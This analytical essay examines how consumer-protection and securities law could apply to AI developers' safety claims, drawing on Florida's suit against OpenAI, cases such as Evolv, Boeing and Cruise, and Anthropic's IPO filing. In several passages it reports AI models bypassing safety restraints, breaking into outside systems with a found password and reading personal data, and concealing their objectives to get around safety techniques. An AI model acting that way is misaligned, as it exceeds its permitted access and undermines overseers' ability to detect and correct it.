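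Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI opens with a screenshot of ChatGPT's parental controls page, which reads "Built with safety in mind", according to Florida Phoenix's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026). The state's first words are "Not so." The Florida Attorney General also quotes OpenAI's website, which calls safety "core to our mission", and a LinkedIn post that says "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". Several other quotations concern ChatGPT's abilities. Altman called GPT-5 a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", and an OpenAI blog post reported that ChatGPT agent "notably surpasses human performance" on realistic data science tasks.

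None of these statements comes from a system card or from the Preparedness Framework. Florida does cite two technical documents, but not as examples of false statements. One is the 2023 GPT-4 Technical Report, in which OpenAI warned that the model "may generate undesirable content such as giving advice on committing crimes". Florida uses the warning to show that OpenAI has known about the danger for years.

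Florida judges the 2024 release of GPT-4o against OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the state says required extensive evaluation of high-risk systems by specialists and outside auditors. Florida alleges that OpenAI moved the launch up to the day before a Google release, cut months of testing to one week, and let Altman overrule staff who wanted more time. It quotes an employee who said the company planned the launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch".

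OpenAI could point to the GPT-4 warning in its defence, since it had told the public about the risk. That would help less against Florida's complaint about the advertisements, which did not disclose that ChatGPT makes mistakes. A customer who sees an advertisement for ChatGPT as a farm manager or health adviser has no reason to look for a warning in a technical report.

Florida comes closest to challenging a stated safety conclusion when it accuses OpenAI of falsely representing that ChatGPT "goes through adequate safety testing". The complaint does not quote OpenAI saying this, so the state has to argue that the company implied it. Florida would have had an explicit claim to challenge if GPT-4o's system card had said the tests were adequate.

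The LinkedIn post is a better target than the general assurances, and the fraud count relies on it. Florida disputes "safe by default" by pointing to the lack of any age check in the free version and to parental controls that work only if a family links its accounts. It also cites researchers who posed as teenagers and obtained suicide notes for an invented 13-year-old girl. OpenAI can answer that the post's wording, that ChatGPT "helps keep" teenagers safe, is weaker than a claim that they are safe. Florida also alleges in the fraud count that OpenAI "has known, or should have known" that ChatGPT was unsafe for teenagers. Alleging that OpenAI "should have known" may not be enough, because fraud ordinarily requires knowledge or recklessness.

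Florida wants civil penalties, restitution, the surrender of profits, and damages, including treble and punitive damages. It seeks to hold Altman personally liable on every count except fraud. It also wants permanent orders barring OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks or failing to warn of them, and from collecting data on children under 13 without notice and parental consent.

So far the courts have dealt mainly with where to hear the case. OpenAI moved it to federal court, citing the complaint's reference to a federal children's privacy law. WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026) reports that Florida replied that it was suing only under state law. Mealey's' *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reports that the federal judge sent the case back to state court in September for lack of jurisdiction.

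On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, reports that the injunction would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent guardrails, bar minors in Florida from ChatGPT, and forbid the company from misrepresenting the product's safety, reliability and accuracy. Uthmeier argues in the motion that OpenAI has publicly endorsed such limits: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast."

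The motion brings the lawsuit closer to the subject matter of safety reports. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) lists incidents cited in the motion in which OpenAI's models bypassed safety restraints, including the Hugging Face break-in and attempted hacks of US government websites. The motion also relies on a report that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, though most of those examined so far are not known to have caused real-world harm. These incidents are evidence about how well OpenAI controls its models, but they prove deception only if OpenAI had told consumers something inconsistent with them.

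OpenAI has defended itself publicly in general terms. After the lawsuit was filed, it pointed to its protections for minors, including an age prediction tool and a more protective mode for users whose age is uncertain. After the motion, a spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Walker and Lotz that the company wanted policies that apply to the whole industry, "not just one company". Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* indicates that OpenAI has invoked the First Amendment in a separate suit by the widow of a man killed in the Florida State University shooting. There is no known ruling on the injunction or on the truth of OpenAI's statements, and Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists no event after the September motion.

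### Cases about measurable claims

Regulators have done better with claims they could check against a record. Evolv Technologies sells AI-assisted security scanners to schools, hospitals and stadiums. In November 2024 the FTC alleged that Evolv had deceptively advertised that its scanners would detect all weapons in schools and ignore harmless personal items. In October 2022 a student was stabbed with a seven-inch knife that had passed through one of the scanners. The school then raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%.

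Evolv settled without a fine. The order prohibits the company from misrepresenting how well its scanners work, including their test results, and required it to let some schools cancel their contracts. Because the claim used the word "all", a single missed knife was enough to refute it. A flat denial of catastrophic risk is just as absolute but much harder to refute.

Pieces Technologies sold hospitals a tool that summarises patients' records, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 0.001%. The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals about the product's safety. Texas did not publish an error rate of its own, and Pieces denied wrongdoing. Under a five-year settlement reached in 2024, which carried no fine, Pieces must explain how it defines and calculates any such figure or have an independent auditor substantiate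 it.

Even if reviewers found no severe errors, they would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 100,000. The rate also depends on the definition of "severe", and a company can lower it by narrowing that definition. Developers face both problems when they report how often a model refuses dangerous requests.

In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had violated New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act and imposed $375 million in civil penalties. Meta said it would appeal. The state had sued in 2023, alleging that Meta had misled the public about children's safety on Facebook and Instagram. Jurors considered a series of statements and omissions, including what Meta had disclosed about its ban on users under 13 and about how common content on teenage suicide was. The state's evidence came largely from inside the company. In one internal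 document from 2021, staff estimated that 100,000 children a day experienced sexual harassment on the platforms. The $375 million total equals 75,000 violations at the legal maximum of $5,000 each, so a small penalty per violation can add up to a large sum when a product has many users.

A related suit against Meta is even more relevant to safety reports because it challenges the company's regular statistical reports on harmful content. In a joint federal complaint in 2023, 33 states cited a report in which Meta said bullying and harassment made up about 0.05% of views on Instagram. In Meta's own user survey, about 28% of respondents said they had witnessed bullying on Instagram in the past week.

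Both figures could be correct. If one view in 2,000 shows bullying, and such views are spread evenly, someone who sees 650 posts in a week has about a 28% chance of seeing bullying at least once. The states argued that Meta misled the public by publishing the reassuring measure and withholding the survey. A developer could do the same with test results by choosing a measure that makes a dangerous ability look rare.

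### Do consumers read safety reports?

A developer could argue that its system card cannot mislead consumers who never open it. This is a serious objection to a private lawsuit in a state that requires reliance, but it is weaker against the FTC, which needs to show only that a statement was likely to mislead its audience. In 2020 the FTC accused Zoom of falsely claiming to offer end-to-end encryption, citing the company's healthcare compliance guides and a technical white paper as well as its blog. Zoom settled, so no court ruled on whether a white paper counts, but the FTC clearly considered technical documents within its reach.

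Some customers read safety reports. A bank or hospital choosing a model may have security staff who study the system card, which may be the developer's most specific statement to them. Evolv and Pieces also sold to institutions, not individual consumers.

For people who don't read a safety report, its conclusion matters most when it is repeated elsewhere. Altman repeated GPT-5.3-Codex's High cybersecurity rating on social media, where it reached many people who had never seen the system card. That rating was a warning, but a reassuring conclusion can spread the same way, through a launch post, a sales presentation or an interview. Once the developer repeats it to sell the product, a regulator can challenge the advertisement and use the report as evidence of what the company knew.

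The puffery doctrine protects the statements that consumers are most likely to see. "Core to our mission" describes an aspiration, and "Built with safety in mind" would be hard to disprove even for a badly designed product. Courts may well dismiss both as puffery. Florida can respond that the phrases take on a more definite meaning alongside the promise about teenagers, as the FTC argued about the "electronic miracle" antenna. But developers are most likely to make claims too specific to be puffery in their safety reports, so an advertisement that repeats a report's conclusion puts a precise claim in front of a large audience.

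It is not certain that a safety report's claims are material. The FTC presumes that safety claims are, but the cases applying that presumption usually involve danger to the buyer, such as from a faulty heater. A person who uses a chatbot to write emails may not care whether a stranger could use it to make a weapon. A developer could try to rebut the presumption with surveys showing that customers ignore such risks. A regulator could reply that people often care how a product affects others, which is why companies advertise fair wages and low pollution.

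### Is a safety report commercial speech?

The First Amendment does not protect commercial speech (roughly, speech that promotes a sale) if it is misleading. It protects scientific and political speech much more strongly. A developer could argue that a safety report is part of a public debate about AI and that ordinary consumer law therefore cannot punish an honest error in it.

*Kasky v. Nike* is the best-known case on this question. In the 1990s critics accused Nike of tolerating abuse, low pay and unsafe conditions in its suppliers' Asian factories. Nike denied the accusations in press releases, newspaper advertisements and letters to university officials. Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued under the state's consumer laws, alleging that these statements were false. Nike replied that it was taking part in a political debate about globalisation.

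The California Supreme Court ruled against Nike in 2002 by four votes to three. The majority considered whether the speaker is engaged in commerce, whether the intended audience is commercial, and whether the message contains factual claims about the speaker's own business or products. The audience can include reporters and reviewers who are likely to pass the message on to buyers. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it in 2003 without deciding the question. Justice Stephen Breyer, who wanted to decide it, thought Nike's commercial and political speech were too closely connected for ordinary advertising rules to apply. Nike then settled for $1.5 million, and no court determined whether its statements were true.

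A system card fits the California test fairly well. The developer sells the model, often publishes the card on launch day, and knows that journalists will report it. The case is weaker for a periodic risk report unconnected to a launch, or for a legally required document written mainly for regulators. The test also binds only California's courts, and a federal court might prefer Breyer's view. Even under that view, the Constitution would not protect a deliberate lie, so it would mainly protect developers that made honest mistakes.

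Two federal appeals court decisions suggest that the same conclusion could have more protection in a report than in an advertisement. Both arose under the Lanham Act, which lets competitors sue over false advertising. In *ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2013), a drug maker challenged a journal article, sponsored by a rival, that found lower death rates among premature babies treated with the rival's drug. The court dismissed the claim, holding that conclusions on a disputed scientific question are not grounds for a lawsuit if the authors describe their data and methods accurately and did not fabricate the data. It also refused to penalise the rival for accurately repeating the article's conclusions in its promotional material.

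In *Eastman Chemical v. PlastiPure* (2014), another court upheld a verdict against a company whose sales brochure suggested that a competitor's plastic released chemicals that act like oestrogen. The company argued that this was an open scientific question, but the court held that a company can be liable for a factual claim in an advertisement even if scientists dispute the claim.

These cases favour a developer that publishes its evidence along with its conclusion. But in a system card the developer judges its own product, and outsiders often cannot repeat the tests. A court might therefore give the card less protection than the journal article in *ONY* received.

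### A firm conclusion and a bare result

Suppose the developer from the invented example writes "The model does not pose a catastrophic risk" in its system card and repeats it on the page where customers subscribe. This is a factual claim about the product, and an ordinary reader would probably take it to mean that experts had checked and were sure. The FTC would ask what evidence the developer had when it published the claim.

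Twenty attempts would be weak evidence for the claim. If the attempts were independent and none completed the task, the model's true success rate could still be as high as about 14% per attempt, at 95% confidence. The model's failure to get past stage three makes success less likely than that figure implies, but it is little evidence of what a user could achieve by helping it through the harder stages. A single task also would not cover the other ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe. The developer would need broader tests, trials with people, or strong evidence that its safeguards work. Without them, the claim could be deceptive even if no catastrophe ever happened. The developer's best defence would be that its customers did not care about the risk, but that would be hard to argue if it had put the claim on its subscription page.

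Now suppose the developer publishes only "In the best of 20 attempts, the model completed 3 of 10 stages." If this matches the logs, the sentence is true and the developer already has the evidence for it. Specialists reading the system card would understand that the result covers one task under particular conditions, so a deception case would probably fail as long as the developer left out nothing important.

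The result is riskier on the subscription page, especially under a heading such as "Tested for your safety". Most customers would not know what the ten stages were and would probably conclude that the model was safe. The developer would then need a reasonable basis for that implied claim, as it would for an explicit one. If the developer had withheld the run in which the model completed nine stages, the bare result would be deceptive in either place.

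## What does securities law add when a developer has investors?

Securities law lets investors sue over a false safety claim if they lost money on the developer's shares. They usually have to prove that the developer lied or was reckless, so an honest mistake about a model's dangers is not enough. The main exception is a public share offering, for which a company must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The company is liable for any material falsehood in that statement, even an innocent one. Anthropic took on this liability when it went public in November 2026.

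### Rule 10b-5

Rule 10b-5 is the SEC's general ban on fraud in buying and selling securities. It applies to statements made anywhere, including press releases and interviews, if they are connected with share trading. Suppose the developer from the invented example is listed on a stock exchange. It reports that the model completed three of ten stages, adds that the model does not pose a catastrophic risk, and withholds the run in which the model completed nine. An investor buys shares at $100, then the logs leak and the price drops to $70.

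The investor would first have to identify a false or misleading statement. The published result is a half-truth whether or not the firm conclusion is false.

The statement must also be material. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on how likely the event is and how much it would matter to the company. A small chance of a disaster that would ruin the developer can therefore be material. Harm to other people counts only through its effect on the shares' value, whereas SB 53's stated purpose is to inform the government and the public.

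Scienter is often the hardest element to establish. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, the complaint itself must set out facts that strongly suggest it. In *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007), the Supreme Court held that an inference of fraud must be at least as compelling as any innocent explanation. The withheld log would probably be enough if the people who approved the report had seen it. If only a junior engineer had, the company could plausibly call the omission an oversight.

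Investors must also show that they relied on the statement, but most do not need to have read the system card. Under *Basic*, courts presume that the price of widely traded shares reflects public information, so anyone who buys at that price relies on the information indirectly. A company can rebut the presumption by showing that its statement did not affect the price. In *Goldman Sachs v. Arkansas Teacher Retirement System* (2021), the Supreme Court told lower courts to consider how generic a statement is when they judge whether it affected the price. Goldman had assured investors, among other things, that its clients' interests always came first. In 2023, an appeals court found such assurances too general to have kept the share price up and ruled that the investors could not sue as a class. A precise safety conclusion would be easier to connect to the price.

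Finally, the deception must have caused the loss. Under *Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo* (2005), paying too much for the shares isn't enough. If the shares fell by $30 because a rival released a better model, the investor would recover nothing, even though the developer lied.

Securities law may cover a system card even if the developer wrote it for researchers. In 1998, a federal appeals court considered a suit by investors in Carter-Wallace, a drug company that had advertised its epilepsy drug Felbatol in medical journals. The court held that technical advertisements could be connected with share trading, because financial analysts may use them to value a company. The investors still lost in 2000, because they had not adequately alleged that Carter-Wallace knew its safety claims were false when it made them.

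Rule 10b-5 also covers sales of shares in developers that are not publicly traded. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it filed for its IPO, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Private shares have no public market price, so the presumption from *Basic* does not apply and a buyer generally has to show that the false statement influenced the purchase. A fund that asked for the safety report before investing could probably show this. Theranos, a blood-testing company, never went public, but in 2018 the SEC charged it with raising more than $700 million from investors by lying about its technology and business. The company and its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, settled without admitting the allegations.

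The SEC can enforce Rule 10b-5 without proving reliance or loss. Under section 17(a) of the Securities Act of 1933, it can also act against a company that was merely negligent in what it told buyers of its securities.

### Public offerings and section 11

Section 11 of the same Act applies only to registration statements, but it leaves investors with much less to prove. They must show that the document contained a material misstatement or omission and that they bought shares the company issued under it. They do not have to prove scienter and rarely have to prove reliance. The Supreme Court has called the company's liability "virtually absolute, even for innocent misstatements".

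Directors, the executives who sign the document and the banks that underwrite the offering are also liable, unless they prove that they investigated reasonably and believed its statements. Anthropic's filing listed 22 underwriters (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). All of them had a reason to ask for the evidence behind the company's safety claims.

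Courts judge the registration statement as it stood when it took effect. Anthropic (2026) announced in October that it could not sell any shares until the statement took effect, so it still had time to correct a mistake in its first draft. If the statement took effect in November, a test result from the following January would not make it false unless the result revealed something that was already true in November.

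Potential damages under Section 11 are far larger than SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold its shares at $83 and that they opened at $111.50. Section 11 does not count any loss above the offering price. If the shares had fallen to $60 when investors sued, an investor could claim up to $23 a share, whether they had paid $83 or $111.50. If the shares stood at $90, neither buyer could claim anything. The offering raised $81.3 billion (*Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, CBS News, 2026), so a fall to $60 could in theory cost Anthropic about $22.5 billion if the misstatement caused the entire fall.

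Section 11 does not cover a system card on the developer's website unless the company makes it part of the registration statement. A company can end up doing this without having planned to. In 2004, *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders during the company's IPO, and Google added the interview to its registration statement, which made the company legally responsible for its contents.

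### When is an opinion actionable?

The pension funds in *Omnicare* sued under section 11 after the federal government accused the company of taking kickbacks from drug makers. The Supreme Court held that Omnicare's statement that it believed its contracts were lawful, if sincere, was not an untrue statement of fact, even if the belief was wrong. But an opinion is actionable if the speaker does not hold it or if it contains a false fact. In the invented example, "We are about 90% confident" would be actionable if the executives were really 50% confident. The claim that two outside experts saw no sign of danger would also be actionable if one of them had objected.

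An opinion can also mislead investors about its basis. The Supreme Court imagined a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer, or while knowing that the federal government disagrees. Investors would reasonably assume that the company had taken legal advice and knew of no such disagreement. Similarly, a developer that writes "we believe our safeguards are adequate" implies that it has seriously tested them. But the Court did not require companies to disclose every doubt. If six senior lawyers approve a practice and one junior lawyer has reservations, the company can usually leave out the reservations.

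This makes wording unusually important in a registration statement. Suppose a developer investigates thoroughly, concludes that its model is safe, and is wrong. If it wrote "The model does not pose a catastrophic risk", a court could treat the sentence as a false statement of fact, and the developer's honesty would be no defence. If it wrote "We believe that the model does not pose a catastrophic risk", investors would probably lose. A court might treat the first sentence as an opinion too, since it obviously involves judgement, but the developer could not count on that. Under Rule 10b-5 the wording matters little, because an honest developer lacks scienter whichever sentence it uses.

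The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, applied *Omnicare* to Rule 10b-5 claims in *Tongue v. Sanofi* (2016). Sanofi had publicly expressed optimism that US regulators would approve its multiple sclerosis drug Lemtrada, without mentioning that they had repeatedly criticised the design of its trials. The court ruled for Sanofi, reasoning that sophisticated investors expect a regulator to raise objections during a review and that nothing Sanofi had said conflicted with the criticism. A developer that hadn't disclosed an outside evaluator's criticism of its tests could use the same reasoning, but its case would be weaker if it had told investors that the evaluator endorsed the tests.

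### Silence and forecasts

Macquarie Infrastructure owned a business that stored fuel oil. In 2016 an international body adopted a rule that would sharply limit the sulphur in ships' fuel from 2020, threatening demand for one of the main products the business stored. Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its reports to investors. In 2018 it announced that customers were using less of its storage, and its shares fell about 41%. Moab Partners, an investor, argued that SEC rules had required Macquarie to disclose the threat.

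The Supreme Court held unanimously in 2024 that silence of this kind does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that bans misleading statements, even if the company had a duty to speak. That part prohibits leaving out facts needed to keep "statements made" from being misleading, so an omission violates it only if it makes a statement misleading. The Court did not decide whether other parts of the rule cover pure silence. Section 11 does cover it, because it also penalises leaving out facts that a registration statement must contain.

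A frontier developer can seldom rely on *Macquarie*, because it has usually said something about safety, even if only in the documents that SB 53 requires.

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act created a safe harbour that protects a company from private lawsuits over a forecast if the company labels it as one and includes meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Even without warnings, investors must prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false. The safe harbour does not protect statements of present fact, even when they are attached to a forecast. It might cover "no user will get this model past stage three within a year", but would not cover "no user has got past stage three so far".

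Congress excluded IPOs from the safe harbour. A company going public has no record of earlier forecasts that investors could use to judge its new ones, and it has a strong incentive to be optimistic. The statute also limits the protection to companies that already file regular reports with the SEC, which leaves out most private developers. Alphabet and Meta can therefore use the safe harbour for forecasts about their models. Anthropic can use it for forecasts it makes now that it is public, but not for those in its IPO documents.

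Companies going public do have an older defence that courts developed, the "bespeaks caution" doctrine. Under it, specific warnings can stop a forecast from being misleading, but boilerplate about risk is not enough. In 1993 an appeals court used the doctrine to dismiss a suit over bonds for Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino. The prospectus had expressed the belief that the casino would earn enough to repay its debts, but it had also described in detail why it might not.

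### Cases about physical safety

As far as is known, no court has ruled on a securities claim about a safety conclusion in a system card. The closest ruling concerns self-driving cars. In October 2023 a car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. Investors sued Cruise, GM and several executives, alleging that they had misled the market about the technology and the accident. In March 2025 a federal court in Michigan dismissed part of the case and let key claims proceed.

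Pao and colleagues describe how the court treated two phrases that Cruise considered interchangeable. Cruise had called its cars "fully driverless", and the court held that investors would take this to mean only that nobody sat behind the wheel, which was true. Cruise had also said the cars had "Level 4" autonomy. SAE International, an engineering body, defines a Level 4 car as one that does all the driving under specified conditions and does not need a person to take over. The court could measure the claim against this definition, so it let the investors proceed with it.

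If a developer told investors that its models posed no catastrophic risk, a court might test that claim against SB 53's numerical definition, even if the developer had meant something vaguer. A court could also use the developer's own scale. For example, the claim that a model is "below our High threshold" is testable if the company has published what High means.

After the accident, Cruise also publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, and did not mention the dragging. Federal and state rules required Cruise to report the accident, but the full account became public only after California's motor vehicle regulator had suspended its permit. The court compared the regulatory record with Cruise's public statements and found the differences enough for the investors to plead both falsity and scienter. That allowed the case to continue but did not establish fraud. The regulatory record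 was not fully reliable either. In 2024, Cruise admitted that it had given federal regulators a false report about the crash and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

The SEC has penalised Boeing for firmly stating that an aircraft was safe. After a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, Boeing assured the public in a press release that the model was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". According to the SEC, an internal safety review had already found that the flight control software involved in the crash posed a continuing safety problem, and Boeing had begun to redesign it. A second crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, brought the death toll to 346. In 2022, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, Boeing agreed to pay $200 million and its former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, agreed to pay $1 million.

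Boeing's comparison was so broad that it might have counted as puffery in an advertisement. It became a serious misstatement because Boeing published it in response to a specific safety concern while knowing of a specific defect.

The SEC sued the Brazilian mining company Vale over its sustainability reports, which were much like safety reports. Vale had claimed in them that it followed the strictest international practices and that independent auditors had certified all its dams as stable. In January 2019 a Vale dam at Brumadinho collapsed and killed 270 people. The SEC alleged that Vale had known for years that the dam fell short of international safety standards and had obtained stability certificates by fraud. Vale settled in 2023 for $55.9 million, on charges that did not require proof of intent.

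In both cases the SEC relied on internal knowledge that contradicted the company's public assurance, and it acted only after people had died. A developer whose records support its conclusion is in a much better position than either company. However, neither settlement shows how a court would treat an honest conclusion that proved disastrous.

### Anthropic's registration statement

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, refers on its cover to the company's "commitment to" AI safety and responsibility. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Anyone can check this legal structure, but the general commitment to safety is probably puffery.

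Anthropic gave about 90 of the roughly 300 pages in its SEC filing to risk factors, the section in which a company tells investors what could go wrong. *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026) quotes the company's concession that its safeguards are incomplete and its warning that AI systems could take harmful actions on a large scale without human intervention. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) describes Anthropic's disclosure that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. One model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then changed system settings and read someone's personal information.

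Anthropic also told investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviour. It warned that its ability to measure alignment, meaning how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends, "may decline as a result" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). This warning weakens the evidence on which Anthropic would base any safety conclusion it publishes.

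These passages mix several kinds of statement, with different legal weaknesses.

| What Anthropic told investors | Kind of statement | What could make it actionable |
|---|---|---|
| Four models gained unauthorised access to outside systems | Fact | Anthropic knew of a fifth, or left out a much worse detail |
| It found no evidence that these models pursued goals beyond their tasks or tried to evade oversight | Fact about an investigation | Anthropic already had a transcript showing that one did |
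| Its most capable models have shown abilities that could give "meaningful assistance" to people seeking dangerous weapons | Judgement about the present | The assistance was far greater than the wording suggests |
| Future models "are expected to" show such abilities | Forecast | Anthropic did not really expect this |
| Its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented" | Fact and warning | Anthropic hid a failure much more serious than investors would assume |
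| Its ability to measure alignment "may decline" | Warning | The ability had already declined materially |
| "We believe" that AI will rapidly transform every sector of the economy | Opinion about the future | The executives did not believe it, or had no basis for it |

Most of the statements about danger are admissions that could put buyers off, so investors could complain only if the truth was worse than stated. None of them is a reassuring conclusion about safety, though the finding of "no evidence" comes closest.

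A warning can mislead if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2018 Google discovered a flaw that had exposed the personal data of users of its social network, Google+. Its parent company, Alphabet, then told investors in quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. A federal appeals court held in 2021 that investors could sue over this, and Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024. Anthropic's sentence on safeguards avoids this problem by saying that people have already circumvented them. The phrase "may decline" is more vulnerable, because if internal research had already shown that Anthropic's alignment tests were catching fewer problems, an investor could argue that the company had described a present weakness as a future one.

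Anthropic added a related warning on 2 November, in the first amendment to its filing. It wrote that, based on internal estimates and expectations for future models, it "may imminently meet" the "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Rijo explains that meeting the threshold would trigger extra safety rules. According to Hunt's (2026) summary, *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A*, the company also told TechCrunch that its current models had not crossed the threshold.

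The warning in the filing and the denial to TechCrunch are consistent, but investors would challenge them differently. The denial is a firm conclusion about the present, so a memo showing that a current model had met the definition would contradict it. Because Anthropic made the denial to a journalist, Rule 10b-5 would apply and an investor would have to prove scienter. The warning carries liability under section 11. It would be misleading if Anthropic had already met the threshold when the registration statement took effect, and the company could not defend itself by saying that it hadn't noticed.

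The second amendment, on 10 November, set a price range of $70 to $78 (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range*, 2026).

Other frontier developers have the same exposure or soon will. SpaceX, which also trains AI models, raised $75 billion in its IPO in June, so section 11 applies to what it told investors about those models. In September, Semafor reported in *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) that the law firms Cooley and Wachtell were working on an offering for OpenAI. Google and Meta have had public shareholders for years and describe AI risks in their annual reports.

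### Does the filing play down the danger?

Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats most alignment problems as ordinary business matters. He thinks Anthropic wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. He also thinks the company understates how much it would sacrifice for safety. He notes that it will accept embedded outside evaluators even if other developers don't, but will carry out the rest of a plan called "Pacing the Frontier" only if the whole industry joins in.

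The sentence on existential risk supports his first complaint. Anthropic wrote that concerns had been raised "both within our organization and by other researchers", regulators and others that advanced AI without proper safeguards could pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity. Taken literally, this means that some people are worried. It would be true even if Anthropic's management considered the worries absurd, and no later event could show it to be false.

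Some of Anthropic's leaders have been much more direct elsewhere. Nolan points out that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. In September Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". The State of AI reports that he put his own estimate above 10% within the decade and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, and it identifies the forthcoming filing as a disclosure problem for that reason.

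An investor could argue that the sentence on existential risk is a half-truth, because it attributes the concern to unnamed people "within our organization" without saying that the chief executive shares it. That omitted fact seems material. Bot Mutiny calculates that Anthropic's outstanding shares were worth roughly $1 trillion at the proposed price range, so a 10% chance of losing everything would be an expected loss of about $100 billion. Human extinction would leave no investors to sue, but lesser catastrophes could also ruin the company. Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

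The lawsuit would probably still fail. Amodei and Hubinger gave their estimates publicly, so Anthropic could argue that the market already knew them and that the omission misled nobody. The estimates are also personal opinions about AI in general rather than findings about Anthropic's models, and securities law does not normally require a company to publish its executives' opinions of this kind.

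The case for the filing is that many of its warnings are specific and unflattering. Anthropic told investors that its models had broken into other organisations' systems, that some could help people who want to build weapons, and that the models' capabilities might advance faster than its ability to develop safety measures. Mills calls the filing an "unusually candid warning" about building a business on technology that may become increasingly difficult to control. Its risk factors run to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing, but length proves little because lawyers add warnings to protect the company.

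Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic counts harm to the public only as a possible cost to itself. That is largely the purpose of a prospectus, since SEC rules require companies to disclose the factors that make the investment risky. Readers therefore have little reason to expect a balanced assessment of the danger to everyone else, and Chakravorti proposes a separate "Public Risk Statement" to provide one.

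Both assessments of the filing are partly right. The filing openly describes what Anthropic's models have done and where its safeguards fall short, but gives investors little idea of how likely the company thinks a catastrophe is.

### Safety reports as evidence

Investors and regulators can compare a registration statement with everything else the developer has written. Chakravorti quotes Anthropic's warning that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". Those statements include safety reports such as its system cards and Risk Reports.

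Suppose a developer's prospectus says that its models "could in future" help novices make weapons, while a system card from the previous month concludes that one of them already can. An investor would cite the card to show that the prospectus was misleading. Under section 11, that might be enough. Under Rule 10b-5, the card would also help to prove scienter, since the company would struggle to deny knowing what it had published. But the company would have a good defence if the market had also read the card, because the truth was already public. A confidential report to a regulator would be riskier for the company, since investors could not have known what was in it.

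Under the 1995 Act, investors usually cannot demand a company's internal records until the court decides whether their complaint is strong enough to proceed, yet the complaint must already contain detailed evidence of falsity and scienter. Investors therefore depend on leaks, former employees, and documents that the law forces a company to produce. In the Cruise case, the evidence came from the regulatory record.

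AI laws are adding to the internal records that investors could use as evidence. Connecticut's recent S.B. 5, like SB 53, requires that officers and directors receive quarterly summaries of employees' warnings. Pao and colleagues point out that if a catastrophic event caused the share price to drop, investors could use those summaries to allege that the directors knew the company's reassurances were false.

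An executive can also make a false claim by repeating a true statement from a safety report too broadly. Pao and colleagues give the example of a transparency report that describes incident reporting for one family of models. If the chief executive then tells investors that this reporting covers every system customers build on those models, the report shows that the claim is wrong. An executive could similarly overstate a safety conclusion that covers only one version of a model with one set of tools.

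A state could also use what a developer tells investors to challenge its safety reports. Anthropic has told investors in its registration statement that its most capable models have shown abilities that could meaningfully assist people seeking dangerous weapons. If the company wrote in a system card that one of those models gave no such help, California's attorney general could cite the registration statement as evidence that the card was false.

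Few investors have sued over AI so far. Pao and colleagues cite a Cornerstone Research count of 16 AI-related securities class actions in 2025, up from 15 in 2024 and 7 in 2023. Investors file a little over 200 securities class actions of all kinds in a typical year. Many of the AI cases accuse companies of exaggerating what their technology can do or how much money it will make, so the count is weak evidence of how often a safety conclusion would lead to a lawsuit.

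## Why might the threat of liability favour vague wording?

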